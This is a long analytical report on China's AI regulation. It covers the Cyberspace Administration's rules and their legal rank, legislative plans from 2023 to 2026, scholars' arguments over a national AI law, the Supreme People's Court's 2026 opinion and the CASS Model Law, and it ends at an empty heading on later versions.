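# Chinese legal scholars on the Cyberspace Administration's AI rules and a national AI law

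## The existing rules and the AI law in official legislative plans, 2023 to 2026

China regulates artificial intelligence mainly through rules that each address one technology or problem. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the central internet regulator, has issued most of them, often jointly with ministries. As of early November 2026, China still had no comprehensive national law covering AI across sectors. The cabinet and the national legislature have both mentioned such legislation in their law-making plans since 2023, and several groups of legal scholars have published their own complete drafts.

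### The regulator and the rank of its rules

The CAC took on its present role in 2014, when the State Council (the cabinet) put it in charge of internet content. It also serves as the office of the Communist Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which gives it considerable political weight, but the rules it issues rank fairly low in the legal order.

National laws rank just below the constitution. The National People's Congress (NPC) passes some of them, but its Standing Committee (NPCSC) passes most. The State Council's administrative regulations rank next. Ministries and agencies such as the CAC issue departmental rules, which rank below both and may not contradict them.

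The rank of a legal instrument determines which penalties it can create. Under the Administrative Penalty Law, only a national law can provide for detention, while a State Council regulation can create any lesser penalty. Where no law or regulation covers the conduct, a departmental rule can create only a warning, a public notice of criticism or a limited fine. The State Council has capped such fines at 100,000 yuan (roughly $14,000), or 200,000 yuan where the conduct has harmed life, health or financial security, and must approve anything higher. To threaten a large company with a serious fine, the CAC therefore has to use the penalties in a statute such as the Cybersecurity Law or the Personal Information Protection Law.

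Similarly, a departmental rule cannot create a new permit. The CAC can require filing, which means registering an algorithm, model or service with the regulator, but a true licensing system for AI would need a law or a State Council regulation.

Courts also treat the levels differently. In suits against government agencies, judges base their decisions on laws and regulations and only "refer to" departmental rules, which lets them disregard a rule that conflicts with a higher-level law or regulation. In private disputes, a contract that breaks a mandatory provision of a law or a State Council regulation is generally void, but breaching a CAC rule does not by itself void a contract.

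The main AI measures, in the order in which they took effect, are these:

- Recommendation algorithms (March 2022): platforms must let users switch off personalised recommendations, and services able to sway public opinion must file their algorithms with the CAC.
- Deep synthesis, the official term for generating or altering faces, voices, text and scenes by algorithm (January 2023): providers must verify their users' identities and label output that could mislead the public.
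- The Interim Measures on public generative AI services (August 2023): providers must use lawfully obtained training data and keep prohibited content out of the output, and services able to sway opinion must also pass a security assessment and file their algorithms.
- Labelling of AI-generated content (September 2025): providers must add a label that people can see or hear and a hidden one in the file's metadata.
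- The AI provision of the Cybersecurity Law (January 2026): the state is to support AI research, training data and computing power, and to strengthen ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety supervision.

Only the last of these has the rank of a national law, and it is the least detailed. It sets out what the state should do but places no specific duty on developers. The detailed obligations remain in departmental rules.

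### 2023 and 2024: a named draft, but only in preparation

The State Council and the NPCSC each publish an annual legislative work plan. The State Council's plan covers bills that ministries draft and it submits to the legislature, while the NPCSC's covers what the legislature expects to consider. Both plans distinguish projects due that year from preparatory items, which officials are to study or draft with no commitment to a vote. Much of the confusion about China's AI law comes from overlooking this distinction.

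The State Council (2023) released its 2023 legislative plan on 6 June. The attached project list, the State Council's *《国务院2023年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* (2023), has two groups of bills. The first group, labelled *ni tiqing* ("intends to submit"), contains 17 numbered bills and lists the ministry or agency responsible for drafting each. The second group, labelled *yubei tiqing* ("prepares to submit"), is a single unnumbered paragraph of 34 more bills, with no drafters listed. It includes the "draft artificial intelligence law" (人工智能法草案), between a radio and television law and a pharmacists law.

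Two days after the release, Global Times' *Draft AI law to be reviewed by China's top legislature* (2023) reported that a draft would go to the NPCSC that year. The list does not support this. The mistake is easy to make because both Chinese phrases contain the verb "submit", and an English summary can omit the word before it. In the same document, the State Council made the CAC responsible for drafting two administrative regulations due that year, one on the protection of minors online and the other on network data security. The State Council had issued both by the end of September 2024.

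The legislature was more guarded and listed no AI law among the 130 projects in its plan for the five-year term that ends in 2028. The NPCSC published the plan in September 2023, and NPC Observer (2023), a site that tracks the Chinese legislature, translated it in full. The NPCSC expects to take up 79 of the projects during the term, including a revision of the Cybersecurity Law (project 79), while the other 51 need more work first. AI appears only in a general clause after the list of 79, which allows the NPCSC to schedule whatever laws or decisions it needs to advance several Party priorities, among them "the healthy development of artificial intelligence". NPC Observer adds that these five-year plans are non-binding guidelines and that the NPCSC adjusts its agenda through the annual plans.

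The secondary accounts disagree again about the 2024 plan, which the State Council's General Office issued on 9 May. Wininger (2024), in *China's State Council Releases 2024 Legislative Work Plan*, counted 21 bills for submission and mentioned separately that the draft AI law and a revised Trademark Law were "prepared to be submitted". Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, said more explicitly that the draft had "once again been included as a preparatory project". By contrast, *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024), by the law firm Akin Gump, said the State Council would submit the draft that year. The note is dated 16 April, more than three weeks before the General Office issued the plan, and does not distinguish between firm and preparatory items. The other two accounts are the better evidence. They agree with each other, and their wording matches the previous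 year's *yubei tiqing* formula.

The legislature's own plan is similar. The NPCSC's *全国人大常委会2024年度立法工作计划* (2024), which its leadership finalised on 16 April, lists AI at the very end of the preparatory items, among legislative projects on "internet governance and the healthy development of artificial intelligence". The bodies concerned were to continue research and drafting, and the NPCSC would schedule deliberation "as circumstances allow" (视情安排审议). Unlike the State Council, the NPCSC named a subject for possible legislation rather than using the title "artificial intelligence law", so the result could be one statute, several, or amendments to existing ones.

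### 2025: the title disappears

The State Council's 2025 legislative plan does not name an AI law. *国务院办公厅关于印发《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》的通知* (2025) lists 16 bills for submission and 25 in preparation, and none of the 41 concerns AI. The plan mentions AI only in a short sentence at the end of a paragraph on science, education and culture, which calls for the government to "advance legislative work on the healthy development of artificial intelligence" (推进人工智能健康发展立法工作). The published version is marked as abridged, so the complete plan may contain more. However, the attached project list shows no sign of a gap, and its preparatory bills match those in the main text.

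The significance of the change is uncertain. The State Council had adopted the legislature's looser phrase, which leaves open whether there will be a single law. But it also told officials to continue the work, so it would be too strong to say it had dropped the project. Elsewhere in the plan, it encouraged local governments to make "small, fast, flexible" legislation (*xiao kuai ling*), a policy phrase for short, quickly made rules that each address one problem. The CAC's AI rules are close to that model, although the State Council was not discussing AI in that passage.

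The NPCSC's *全国人大常委会2025年度立法工作计划* (2025) again lists AI among the preparatory items, this time next to legislation on "governing illegal online conduct", with the same instruction to research and draft and the same reservation about timing. Its firm list of 23 bills for first review includes the Cybersecurity Law revision, which had been on the equivalent list in 2024 but was delayed a year. The NPCSC passed the revision in October 2025, adding the AI provision now in force to an existing statute.

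### 2026: a promise in the preface and nothing in the list

On 9 March 2026 Zhao Leji, the NPCSC's chairman, delivered its annual work report, in which the committee planned several legislative items for emerging sectors, according to China Daily's *Emerging sectors in legislative focus* (2026). On AI, the committee committed to strengthening legislative research, according to the Chinese-language Global Times (2026). Xu Anbiao, a member of the NPCSC, told the same paper that AI legislation was a difficult problem worldwide and that China had to balance regulating the technology with safeguarding it. The justice minister, He Rong, spoke that month of speeding up research on AI legislation during the year.

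Both annual plans came out on 11 May. The State Council's has attracted more attention, and its two parts do not match. In its preface, the cabinet promised that "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence will be accelerated", according to the translation in China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). It also promised better legislation on what it called the common elements of AI (data, computing power, algorithms, intellectual property, network security and supply chains) and rules for key applications. MLex, a regulatory news service, separately reports the same commitments in *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). The language was stronger than in 2025, because the word "comprehensive" and the promise to speed up legislation were both new.

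The itemised projects suggest that an AI bill is unlikely that year. They include 14 bills for submission and 28 in preparation, none of which is an AI law. The State Council planned to make or revise 24 administrative regulations. None is an AI regulation, although the CAC is to help draft one of them, a revision of the general rules on internet information services. *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026), a short report on the two plans by the state news agency Xinhua, does not mention AI.

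The NPCSC's *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026) kept the AI law as a preparatory item, as it had been for the previous two years. The wording on AI, the instruction to research and draft, and the phrase "as circumstances allow" were unchanged, though the neighbouring topic was now "governing online violence". The cabinet's plan stated the law as an aim but gave it no entry of its own.

### What a place in the plans is worth

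The progress of other bills suggests that these listings are a limited guide to when a law will pass. A telecommunications law was in preparation in the State Council's 2023 list and was still in preparation in 2025 and 2026. The pharmacists law, listed next to the AI law in 2023, was again among the preparatory bills in 2026. The national development planning law, however, was preparatory in 2023, became a firm item in 2025, with the National Development and Reform Commission as drafter, and passed in 2026. The Trademark Law revision was a firm item for the State Council in 2025 and by 2026 was under continuing review in the legislature. Even a firm listing does not guarantee speed. The State Council intended to submit a social assistance bill in 2023 and had to list it again in 2025.

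A listing is good evidence that officials want legislation on a subject. For firm items, the State Council's plan also names the body responsible for drafting the bill. Listings don't describe a bill's content, and preparatory items have no date. The AI law has never been a firm item in these plans, so they have never named the body that would draft it. The CAC would be an obvious candidate given its AI rules, though this is a guess.

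Absence from the list does not rule out an AI bill. In 2026 both bodies left themselves room to take up unlisted projects, and both mentioned the development of "new productive forces", a Party slogan for growth led by advanced technology, as a reason for doing so. An AI bill would easily fit that reason. There is also a small precedent for a vague commitment becoming a listed project. In 2025 the State Council wrote that it would "advance" legislation on outward investment, in much the same terms as it used for AI and also without listing a project. A year later a regulation on outward investment was fourth on its list of regulations, with three named drafters, while AI legislation was still unlisted.

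### Ministry statements since July 2026

Since the plans appeared, the clearest signals have come from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning ministry. At an economic press conference on 31 July, its spokesperson, Jiang Yi, reported growth above 30 per cent in AI-related industries, then said the next steps for the AI industry included speeding up "the legislative process for the artificial intelligence law", as Zhang and Liu (2026) reported for the state broadcaster in *超30%增速 人工智能成为经济增长的澎湃动力源*. The title "artificial intelligence law" had last appeared in a State Council plan two years earlier. The Hong Kong Economic Journal's fuller account, *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*, adds that Jiang wanted a governance scheme with Chinese characteristics and a response to AI's effects on jobs and incomes.

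Chen (2026), in *司法部杨向斌：数字时代下应推进人工智能相关立法*, reported on 2 November that Yang Xiangbin, who heads the justice ministry's bureau for public legal services, had called for progress on AI-related legislation at a Beijing seminar but gave no timetable. The next day Wang Ruomeng, deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, said that China would systematically review its experience of AI governance and speed up "foundational and comprehensive" legislation, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). This legislation would serve as the main frame of a wider body of AI law, and separate legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and key applications would proceed alongside it.

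This wording is close to that of the State Council's May preface, with "foundational" added. It suggests that officials expect narrower legislation to continue under the comprehensive law rather than be replaced by it. Wang gave no date for a draft. The NPCSC normally reads a bill three times, at sessions about two months apart, so even a bill submitted in early 2027 would be unlikely to become law before the middle of that year.

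## What scholars say of the CAC's rules and of the case for a single law

Most legal scholars who write about a national AI law accept the CAC's rules as a reasonable start. Some want a statute soon, while others would let regulators and courts gain more experience first. Both groups see many of the same weaknesses in the current rules and disagree mainly about whether a single law would fix them.

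### Zhang Linghan and Zhou Hui on the existing rules

Zhang Linghan and Zhou Hui each helped write one of the scholars' draft laws. Zhang is a professor at China University of Political Science and Law in Beijing, where she now heads the institute for AI law. She has served on the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI and contributed to official consultations on China's AI rules, according to Geopolitechs, whose author calls her a close friend. Zhou works at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a research institution under the State Council. In 2024 he was deputy head of the network and information law section at its Institute of Law, according to a journal note that mentions no advisory role.

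Zhang's most detailed reading of a CAC rule is of the one on labelling AI-generated content. In an article translated by Geopolitechs, she explains that the visible label shows people which content is AI-generated, while the hidden one records who generated and spread it. She approves of the way the duties follow the content from generation to distribution. AI services attach the labels, platforms check the metadata and add a notice, app stores check an app's labelling materials, and users declare what they upload. She also credits the CAC with the world's first departmental rule to require such labels. She means the 2022 deep synthesis rules, which the translation misnames as the Interim Measures.

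She has mild reservations. The system mainly determines whether a machine made something, and she expects it to move towards judging "sufficient reliability" as the technology improves. She does not discuss evasion or penalties, both of which soon became problems.

The early figures on labelling are hard to interpret. Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026) reports that major AI services had labelled more than 150 billion pieces of content within four months, and that leading social platforms had put notices on more than 220 million. Neither figure shows how much went unlabelled. Xinhua also cites a team at Xi'an Jiaotong University, which found that users' scepticism towards unfamiliar content had risen by nearly 40 per cent, but it does not name the researchers or describe their method. The team's other figure, a fall in tracing time from 72 hours to 12, compares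 an average with a single cross-border investigation.

Xinhua's reporters also found tools on sale for removing the labels, from 9.9 yuan (about $1.40), and experts told them that the penalties were unclear. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, an essay on how the system developed, describes compliance as partial and argues that recurring enforcement campaigns deter violations in a way that the written rules cannot yet. This reliance on campaigns is roughly what one would expect, since the CAC has little power to create fines of its own.

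Zhou is more critical. He set out his view in a symposium by Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and colleagues (2024), *人工智能法：必要性与可行性*, which Beihang University's social science journal published that May. He considers the CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI useful experiments, but finds them low in legal rank and limited in scope and regulatory tools. He also warns of several agencies regulating the same thing, which Chinese writers call "nine dragons managing the water", and wants a statute to give one authority the lead on AI.

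Zhang says little about rank in her contribution to the symposium. She wants to exempt scientific research and free open-source AI, and to reserve the heavier duties for "critical AI", a category in her group's draft. In *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* (2024), she calls for a statute like the general part of a code, which would set common principles and draw on China's earlier internet legislation. Zhou wants a law largely to make up for what the CAC's rules lack, while Zhang treats the existing rules more as material to build on.

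### The case for going step by step

Chen Lei's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026), in the official newspaper Legal Daily, is the fullest recent defence of the gradual approach. It appeared in July, less than two months after the State Council promised to speed up comprehensive legislation, and includes interviews with Zhi Zhenfeng, a research fellow at CASS's Institute of Law, and Dai Xin, vice-dean of Peking University Law School.

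Zhi favours targeted rules first and a single law once conditions allow. He argues that the short, quickly made rules have dealt with real problems, and that AI's uses differ so much between industries that a law covering everything could end up as empty principle. Court cases, local legislation and pilot schemes would meanwhile supply experience for a national statute. When to write that statute depends, in his view, on three conditions:

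- whether lawmakers understand how AI itself develops;
- whether they understand its uses and the industry well enough to decide what to regulate and how strictly;
- whether they have a firm grasp of the existing rules and how regulators apply them.

None of these has a measurable threshold. Two people could accept all three and still disagree about whether China had met them.

Zhi also wants to move algorithm filing, transparency duties and safety assessment from departmental rules to a higher legal rank "when appropriate", to give them more authority and make them easier to enforce. This is close to Zhou Hui's complaint, but more telling because Zhi is in no hurry for a single law. Even without such a law, a State Council regulation could raise these duties above departmental rank and attach heavier penalties to them.

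Dai traces the rules to regulatory tools that China had already built up for social media, online games and e-commerce, and could reuse for AI. Dai does not list the tools, but identity checks, filing and duties to control content all appear in the CAC's AI rules. Dai would have future legislation concentrate on a framework that identifies the values everyone in the industry must consider and sets out who decides what, and by which procedure.

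China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) combines the two scholars' answers in English, which hides their difference in emphasis. Both spoke to an official newspaper about official policy, so their praise for the current system is weaker evidence than Zhi's request to change part of it.

Not all scholars who favor gradual legislation defend the CAC's existing rules. Zhou Hanhua, also of CASS, thinks it was a mistake to carry the approach of internet regulation over to AI. He argues in *论我国人工智能立法的定位* (2024) that China has treated AI partly as a matter of managing online content, which is a poor fit for a new technology and source of economic growth. He would repeal rules that hold AI back and amend different branches of law in small, quick steps. He warns that a one-size-fits-all statute could do damage that is hard to reverse.

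### Gaps and overlaps

Wang Yi, an editor and legal scholar at CASS, writes in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* (2026) that China's scattered AI provisions leave some matters unregulated, regulate others twice, define similar concepts differently and contradict one another. Wang accepts that separate rules can respond quickly but proposes a dedicated AI law with trustworthiness as its central purpose. Wang mostly cites other scholars for the overlaps and gives no worked example, so the article is better evidence that scholars often make this complaint than that the problem is severe.

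Cheng Ying works at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. In the Beihang symposium, Cheng reported that companies commonly had trouble working out how assessments of large models fit with science and technology ethics reviews, which partly overlap with them. Smaller firms often knew little about the regulatory system, and Cheng feared that giving every firm the same duties would favour large competitors. Cheng does not give the number of companies or describe the survey.

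The gaps are easier to demonstrate. Han Xuzhi, of East China University of Political Science and Law, points out in the same symposium that the CAC's remit confines its rules to AI services, which excludes physical products such as driverless cars and surgical robots. Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024), in *人工智能立法*, list an unclear regulator and rigid methods among five faults in China's AI legislation. *中国人工智能治理体系构建的需求、经验与路径* describes the present mix of policy documents and sector laws as fragmented and slow to respond, although speed is this approach's main selling point.

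The filing system shows why giving the CAC's rules higher legal rank might not be enough on its own. Wang, drawing on the legal scholar Lin Huanmin, notes that filing before launch can become de facto approval, and that a one-off filing reveals little about a model that keeps changing. Wang would require filing with a substantive review for high-risk algorithms, and later filing with continued monitoring for the rest. Zhi's proposal could be read as moving the present system unchanged into a higher-ranking instrument, which would make it more enforceable without fixing either defect.

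### The 2024 Beihang symposium

The journal's editors introduced the symposium by calling faster AI legislation the mainstream academic view, but noted that its aims, structure and specific rules remained in dispute. None of the eight scholars who wrote the seven contributions argues against an AI law, although the symposium's title is a question about whether one is necessary and feasible. Three of them, Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and Yang Jianjun, had worked on draft laws. The symposium is therefore a good guide to how supporters of a law disagreed, but poor evidence of how many scholars opposed one.

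The scholars disagree first about the law's purpose. Yang, of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, wants safety to guide the whole statute, with limits on social scoring, emotion detection and the use of biometric data to evaluate people. Zhao Jingwu and Zhou Ruijue, both of Beihang, think legal scholars have come to focus too much on risk. They say a law should above all promote innovation, by protecting innovators' rights and ensuring a supply of algorithms, computing power and data where the market fails to provide one.

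Han would have the law cover every stage from development to use, including activity abroad that affects Chinese interests. He would exempt pure research, free open-source releases, personal or household use, and military AI. Cheng would define a few areas for close supervision and relax control elsewhere. Han also objects to dividing an AI law into rules on algorithms, computing power and data, because this would blur the line with internet law. Zheng Zhifeng, of Southwest University of Political Science and Law, considers separate legislation on those three elements a necessary supplement to an AI law.

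The scholars also disagree about how much the law should settle. Cheng and Zheng prefer broad provisions to fine detail. Zheng would leave out questions on which there is no consensus, such as property rights in data, and include clauses that defer to other laws. Cheng would leave driverless cars and healthcare largely to sector legislation. Zhou Hui wants the law itself to include more regulatory mechanisms, such as a permit system that uses a negative list of restricted activities.

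### Those who think it is too early

Mei Xiaying, a law professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, argues in *人工智能立法的基本问题* (2025) that the time for a unified AI law is not yet fully ripe. Mei reasons that legislative thinking is still adjusting to the technology, and that law can respond to new technology only to a limited extent and after a delay. Mei also argues that a unified law should offer something new and systematic, starting from deep-learning algorithms and the relationship between humans and machines. On this view, gathering the existing duties into one document would not be enough.

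Yao Xu of Fudan University gives a simpler version of the argument about timing in Southern People Weekly's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026). Yao says the wider effects of a new technology may take about ten years to appear, and so recommends legislating in small, fast steps.

*人工智能风险的法律规制* (2024) warns against China copying the EU's AI Act, arguing that the Act's attempt to regulate all AI risks uniformly makes its risk levels rigid and unscientific. It proposes regulating AI according to the setting in which people use it, and relying on tort law to address much of the harm from commercial AI after it occurs. Its argument against a uniform risk law leaves room for other kinds of AI statute.

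Wang replies that a single law need not cover everything. It could set minimum requirements for data security, explanation and responsibility, and leave the details to rules that agencies can update. The minimum requirements would stay stable as the technology changed. Wang also accepts the point about settings, citing a 2020 article on algorithms by Ding Xiaodong of Renmin University. Wang would vary the duties by use within one statute. Zheng's deliberate gaps serve a similar purpose.

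This answers the worry about speed fairly well. It is a less convincing answer to Mei's demand for something new, because trustworthiness is a broad aim and does not by itself identify a new subject for the law. Also, the more a general statute leaves to later rules, the more the conflicting definitions and repeated assessments could return in those rules.

### The Supreme People's Court opinion

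On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion with 24 articles of guidance on AI disputes. The court (2026) explained in *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* that China had no dedicated AI law, so it worked from existing statutes such as the Civil Code, the Copyright Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Zhao, in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, describes the opinion as a judicial policy document, which guides courts in applying existing law but creates no new law. It is not a formal judicial interpretation.

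The opinion shows how much judges can do without an AI statute. It covers cloned faces and voices, defamatory output and accidents involving driver-assistance systems. Providers become liable for generated content that violates personality rights if they fail to act promptly after a complaint. Those who release free open-source code can avoid liability if they disclose its functions and risks. In 2024, Cheng had argued that an AI law should contain both a notice-and-removal rule and protection for open-source models.

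Copyright in training data is the best example of what remains unsettled. The Interim Measures require lawfully obtained data, but they are a departmental rule, which does not bind courts as a statute does, so they cannot decide which copying the Copyright Law allows. The Supreme People's Court did not settle the question either. Judge Li Jian said in Liu Yan's China Youth Daily report, *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026), that opinions had differed widely during drafting, both on training with copyrighted works without permission and on whether AI output can have copyright.

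*最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解* (An, 2026) reports the arguments on training given in the drafters' commentary. Supporters of free use compare training to human learning and say that it does not normally reproduce the works. They add that licensing huge numbers of works from scattered owners would cost too much. Opponents reply that models sometimes do reproduce works or generate competing ones, and that the purpose of training varies too much for a single answer. They also argue that the fair-use provisions in the Copyright Law and its supporting regulations cannot be read to cover training.

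If that last argument is right, a court cannot easily create the exception. By contrast, the law on personal information already permits reasonable use of information that people have lawfully made public, so a court could hold that training on it is generally lawful unless the person has objected or the effect on them is significant. Cheng's 2024 proposal would supply the missing copyright rule. Training would count as fair use if it transformed the work without interfering with its normal use or unreasonably harming the author. The author would keep the right to be credited but receive no payment.

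People's Court Daily (2026), in *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任*, reports that the drafters thought the courts had too little experience and plan to guide lower courts through reference cases and an online question-and-answer service. The court did not say that it lacked the power to decide, and cases may therefore settle part of the question. If legislation proves necessary, amending the Copyright Law would be enough, so the example makes a stronger case for some legislation than for a single AI law.

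Liability is another matter that only the legislature can change. The opinion makes ordinary fault the general rule, so the injured person must normally prove that the defendant was at fault. Zhao notes that presumed fault and no-fault liability apply only where a law provides for them. Wang, following a 2025 article by Zhou Hui, would presume fault in the design and development of AI and rely mainly on strict liability once a system serves the public. That would need a statute and would reverse the court's choice of ordinary fault, which it made to avoid burdening a young industry. Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University told the state broadcaster, in *人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026), that the biggest dispute during drafting was whether rules would obstruct innovation.

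The number of AI disputes does not settle the argument either. In *Surge in AI-related court cases fuels calls for China to clarify its laws* (2026), Phoebe Zhang reports that experts warn the lack of a unified framework is hampering the courts. Yet in her main example, Hangzhou judges used an existing test for dismissal to rule against a company that had dismissed a worker it said AI could replace. The court's opinion also does little to address the administrative complaints, because it calls for courts and regulators to coordinate but cannot merge their filings and assessments.

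### Local legislation

Local governments are providing some of the experience that Zhi wants to see first. Shenzhen and Shanghai passed AI promotion regulations in 2022, and many more places are now following, according to *AI立法地方探路* (2026) in the state-run weekly *Outlook*. By mid-October 2026, drafts from Jiangsu province and the cities of Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi and Xiamen had reached first review, and Guangzhou's was approaching its third. Guangdong and Hangzhou had sought public comment on theirs. Zhang Linghan told the magazine that local governments were using such legislation to explore approaches for national law, and that she looked forward to the finished regulations and their results.

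The new drafts bring together many duties from the national rules, including safety assessment, ethics review, algorithm filing and labelling. Several go further than the national rules. The Jiangsu draft would require AI providers to explain certain decisions on request in fields such as healthcare, finance and justice. The Hangzhou draft would require them to assess algorithms for fairness and to explain the algorithms' basic principles and limits to users. It also addresses employers who use AI as a pretext for dismissals.

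These differences are useful as experiments, but they could add to the inconsistency that Wang describes, since a company operating in both places might have to meet two standards of explanation. Outlook's interviewees still wanted national rules on responsibility for harm, citizens' rights, governance across regions and intellectual property in training data. Local legislatures cannot settle most of these matters, because Chinese law reserves the basic rules of civil law for national statutes. Most of the drafts had not passed by mid-October, so there was little evidence of how their newer provisions would work.

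## The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences Model Law

On 15 August 2023, the day the Interim Measures took effect, Zhou Hui's team at CASS published a complete draft AI law, called the Model Law, which it has since revised at least three times. The draft's main device is a negative list. Activities on the list would need a government permit, while services not on it would need at most a filing.

### Drafters and status

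The draft came out of a CASS research project, chaired by Zhou, on how China regulates AI and reviews its ethics. DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, published the text in Chinese and English as *Translation: Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0* (2023). Concordia AI, an AI safety group in Beijing, organised the translation.

The Model Law has no official status. Its drafters offered it as a reference for legislative work, and Graham Webster, introducing DigiChina's *Forum* (2023) on the draft, called its connection to any eventual law uncertain. The drafters of the second version included government advisers on AI legislation, according to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024), so officials may consider the team's proposals.

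A model law is good evidence of what its drafters think would work, because they have to specify who decides, by when and with what penalties. It is much weaker evidence of what the legislature will adopt. Webster gives the example of a privacy law that a government office asked scholars to draft. They finished in 2005, but the effort then stalled for years, and little of their text survives in the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021.

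Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China*, cite the same law as an example of experts substantially shaping legislation. Both accounts can be right, since scholars may still influence a law after their own draft is outdated. Wang and his co-authors helped draft the Model Law, so they have some reason to favor the more hopeful reading. Even so, they recommend starting with official guidance, local pilots and targeted rules while a comprehensive law develops gradually.

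### The negative list and the permit

Under Article 23 of version 1.0, a national AI authority would take the lead in writing the list and update it periodically. It would consider how important the AI is to the economy and society, and the harm to national security, the public interest, economic order or the rights of individuals and organisations if someone attacked, tampered with, destroyed, or illegally obtained or used the AI.

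This test is worded almost the same as the one for grading data in Article 21 of the Data Security Law. It suits AI less well because it focuses on interference and misuse, while an AI system can also do harm by malfunctioning. The draft gives no examples of what belongs on the list. Under Article 73, the authority would have to publish the list at least six months before the law took effect.

Article 24 requires a permit before anyone develops or provides listed AI, so a laboratory would need permission to begin the work as well as to release the result. To qualify under Article 25, an applicant must:

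- be a legal person established in China, with a Chinese citizen in charge;
- employ specialists in quality control, safety, human supervision and compliance;
- have sound systems for quality management, data security and ethics review;
- have technical safeguards and an emergency plan suited to the risks;
- have suitable premises, equipment and funding.

A foreign company could therefore apply only through a Chinese subsidiary headed by a Chinese citizen. The application must also include a safety assessment report, a list of technical documents and a summary of logs (Article 26).

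The authority would check the paperwork within 10 working days and decide within 45 days of accepting the application, which it could extend by 10 days (Article 27). It would have to explain any refusal in writing. Each permit would have a fixed term and scope. The holder would have to apply again if technical improvements, new uses or new groups of users changed the risk (Article 29). Since Article 29 does not specify how large the change must be, companies that update their models often could find reapplying a heavier burden than the first application.

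Providers of AI that is not on the list would file within 10 working days of launching a service (Article 44). They would submit their contact details, the product's name and field of use, the types of algorithm, a safety self-assessment and a text for publication. The authority would have 30 working days to register a complete filing and issue a number (Article 45). The procedure is very similar to the CAC's existing algorithm filing, but version 1.0 would apply it to every provider off the list, not just those able to sway public opinion. Because providers would file after launch, filing could not, on paper, become a form of approval.

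### The national AI office

Article 12 creates a National AI Office responsible for both developing and regulating AI, with local counterparts in the provinces and larger cities. Under Article 51 it would write rules, organise technical standards, monitor risks, prepare for emergencies, handle complaints and investigate violations. It would also issue the permits. If it found a significant risk, it could summon a company, require an outside audit and order the company to suspend the activity (Article 54).

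The office would also run a regulatory sandbox, a testing scheme in which companies could have some duties and liabilities reduced (Article 56), and draw up a list of minor violations that carry no penalty (Article 55).

Version 1.0 does not mention the CAC. Article 12 requires other departments to cooperate within their existing responsibilities, and Article 35 leaves the labelling of synthetic content to current national rules. So the CAC's rules would presumably stay in force, and the new office would take charge of AI permits. The draft leaves open whether the CAC would host the office, lose powers to it or regulate alongside it.

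### Duties of developers and providers

Article 71 separates developers, who only design, train and test AI, from providers, who offer it commercially or to the public. Both must test for safety before release, repair defects, guard against harmful bias and carry out ethics reviews. Providers have most of the duties towards the public:

- They must tell people that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious (Article 35).
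- They must explain decisions with a major effect on a person's rights if a user asks (Article 36).
- They must audit their data, models and output at least every two years (Article 46).
- They must give 30 working days' notice before closing a service (Article 48).

Developers must help providers meet these duties. If a safety incident is traced to development, the developer must warn the other providers and suspend or withdraw the product until it has dealt with the problem (Article 34). Qiheng Chen, a contributor to the DigiChina forum, saw this division as a major improvement on the Interim Measures, which treat both groups as service providers. Chen also expected it to stop developers from using trade secrecy as an excuse to withhold help. That seems optimistic, because Article 38 makes developers' duty to share risk records subject to the protection of trade secrets.

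Article 43 adds duties for developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. These developers must manage risks, set fair terms of use and stop serving companies that seriously break the law. They must also set up an independent supervisory body, made up mainly of outsiders, and publish a yearly social responsibility report. Much of this resembles Article 58 of the Personal Information Protection Law, which applies to large internet platforms. But version 1.0 does not define a foundation model or set a minimum size, so a university that develops a small model could have the same duties as a leading company.

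Article 4 states that people must always be able to supervise and control AI. Article 50 requires providers of listed AI to ensure that a person can intervene or take over at any time while a system runs autonomously, but it does not cover unlisted systems or listed systems still in development. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI saw both articles, along with the provisions on foundation models, as further evidence that Chinese and international experts were converging somewhat on the risks of advanced AI.

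### Penalties and liability

A company that breached its duties would first face a warning, an order to correct the problem, confiscation of illegal gains and possibly suspension of the product. If it refused to comply, it could be fined up to 1 million yuan. In serious cases the maximum fine would be 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 4 per cent of the previous year's revenue, and the managers responsible could each be fined up to 1 million yuan (Article 61). A company working without a permit could also be fined 4 per cent of revenue (Article 63). A CAC rule cannot create fines of this size or the permit itself, so both depend on higher-ranking legislation.

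Companies whose compliance systems passed an evaluation could escape administrative penalties, and prosecutors could decide not to bring criminal charges against them (Article 69). In civil cases, developers and providers who had failed in their duties would have to compensate people harmed unless they could prove they were not at fault (Article 66). The Supreme People's Court's 2026 opinion normally requires the injured person to prove fault.

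The penalty chapter also contains apparent numbering errors. Article 61 punishes breaches of Articles 34 to 51, but the duties of developers and providers are in Articles 33 to 50. Its literal wording therefore omits safety testing before release and includes the regulator's own responsibilities. Article 63 cites a provision on answering public questions instead of the permit requirement.

### Versions 1.1, 2.0 and 3.0

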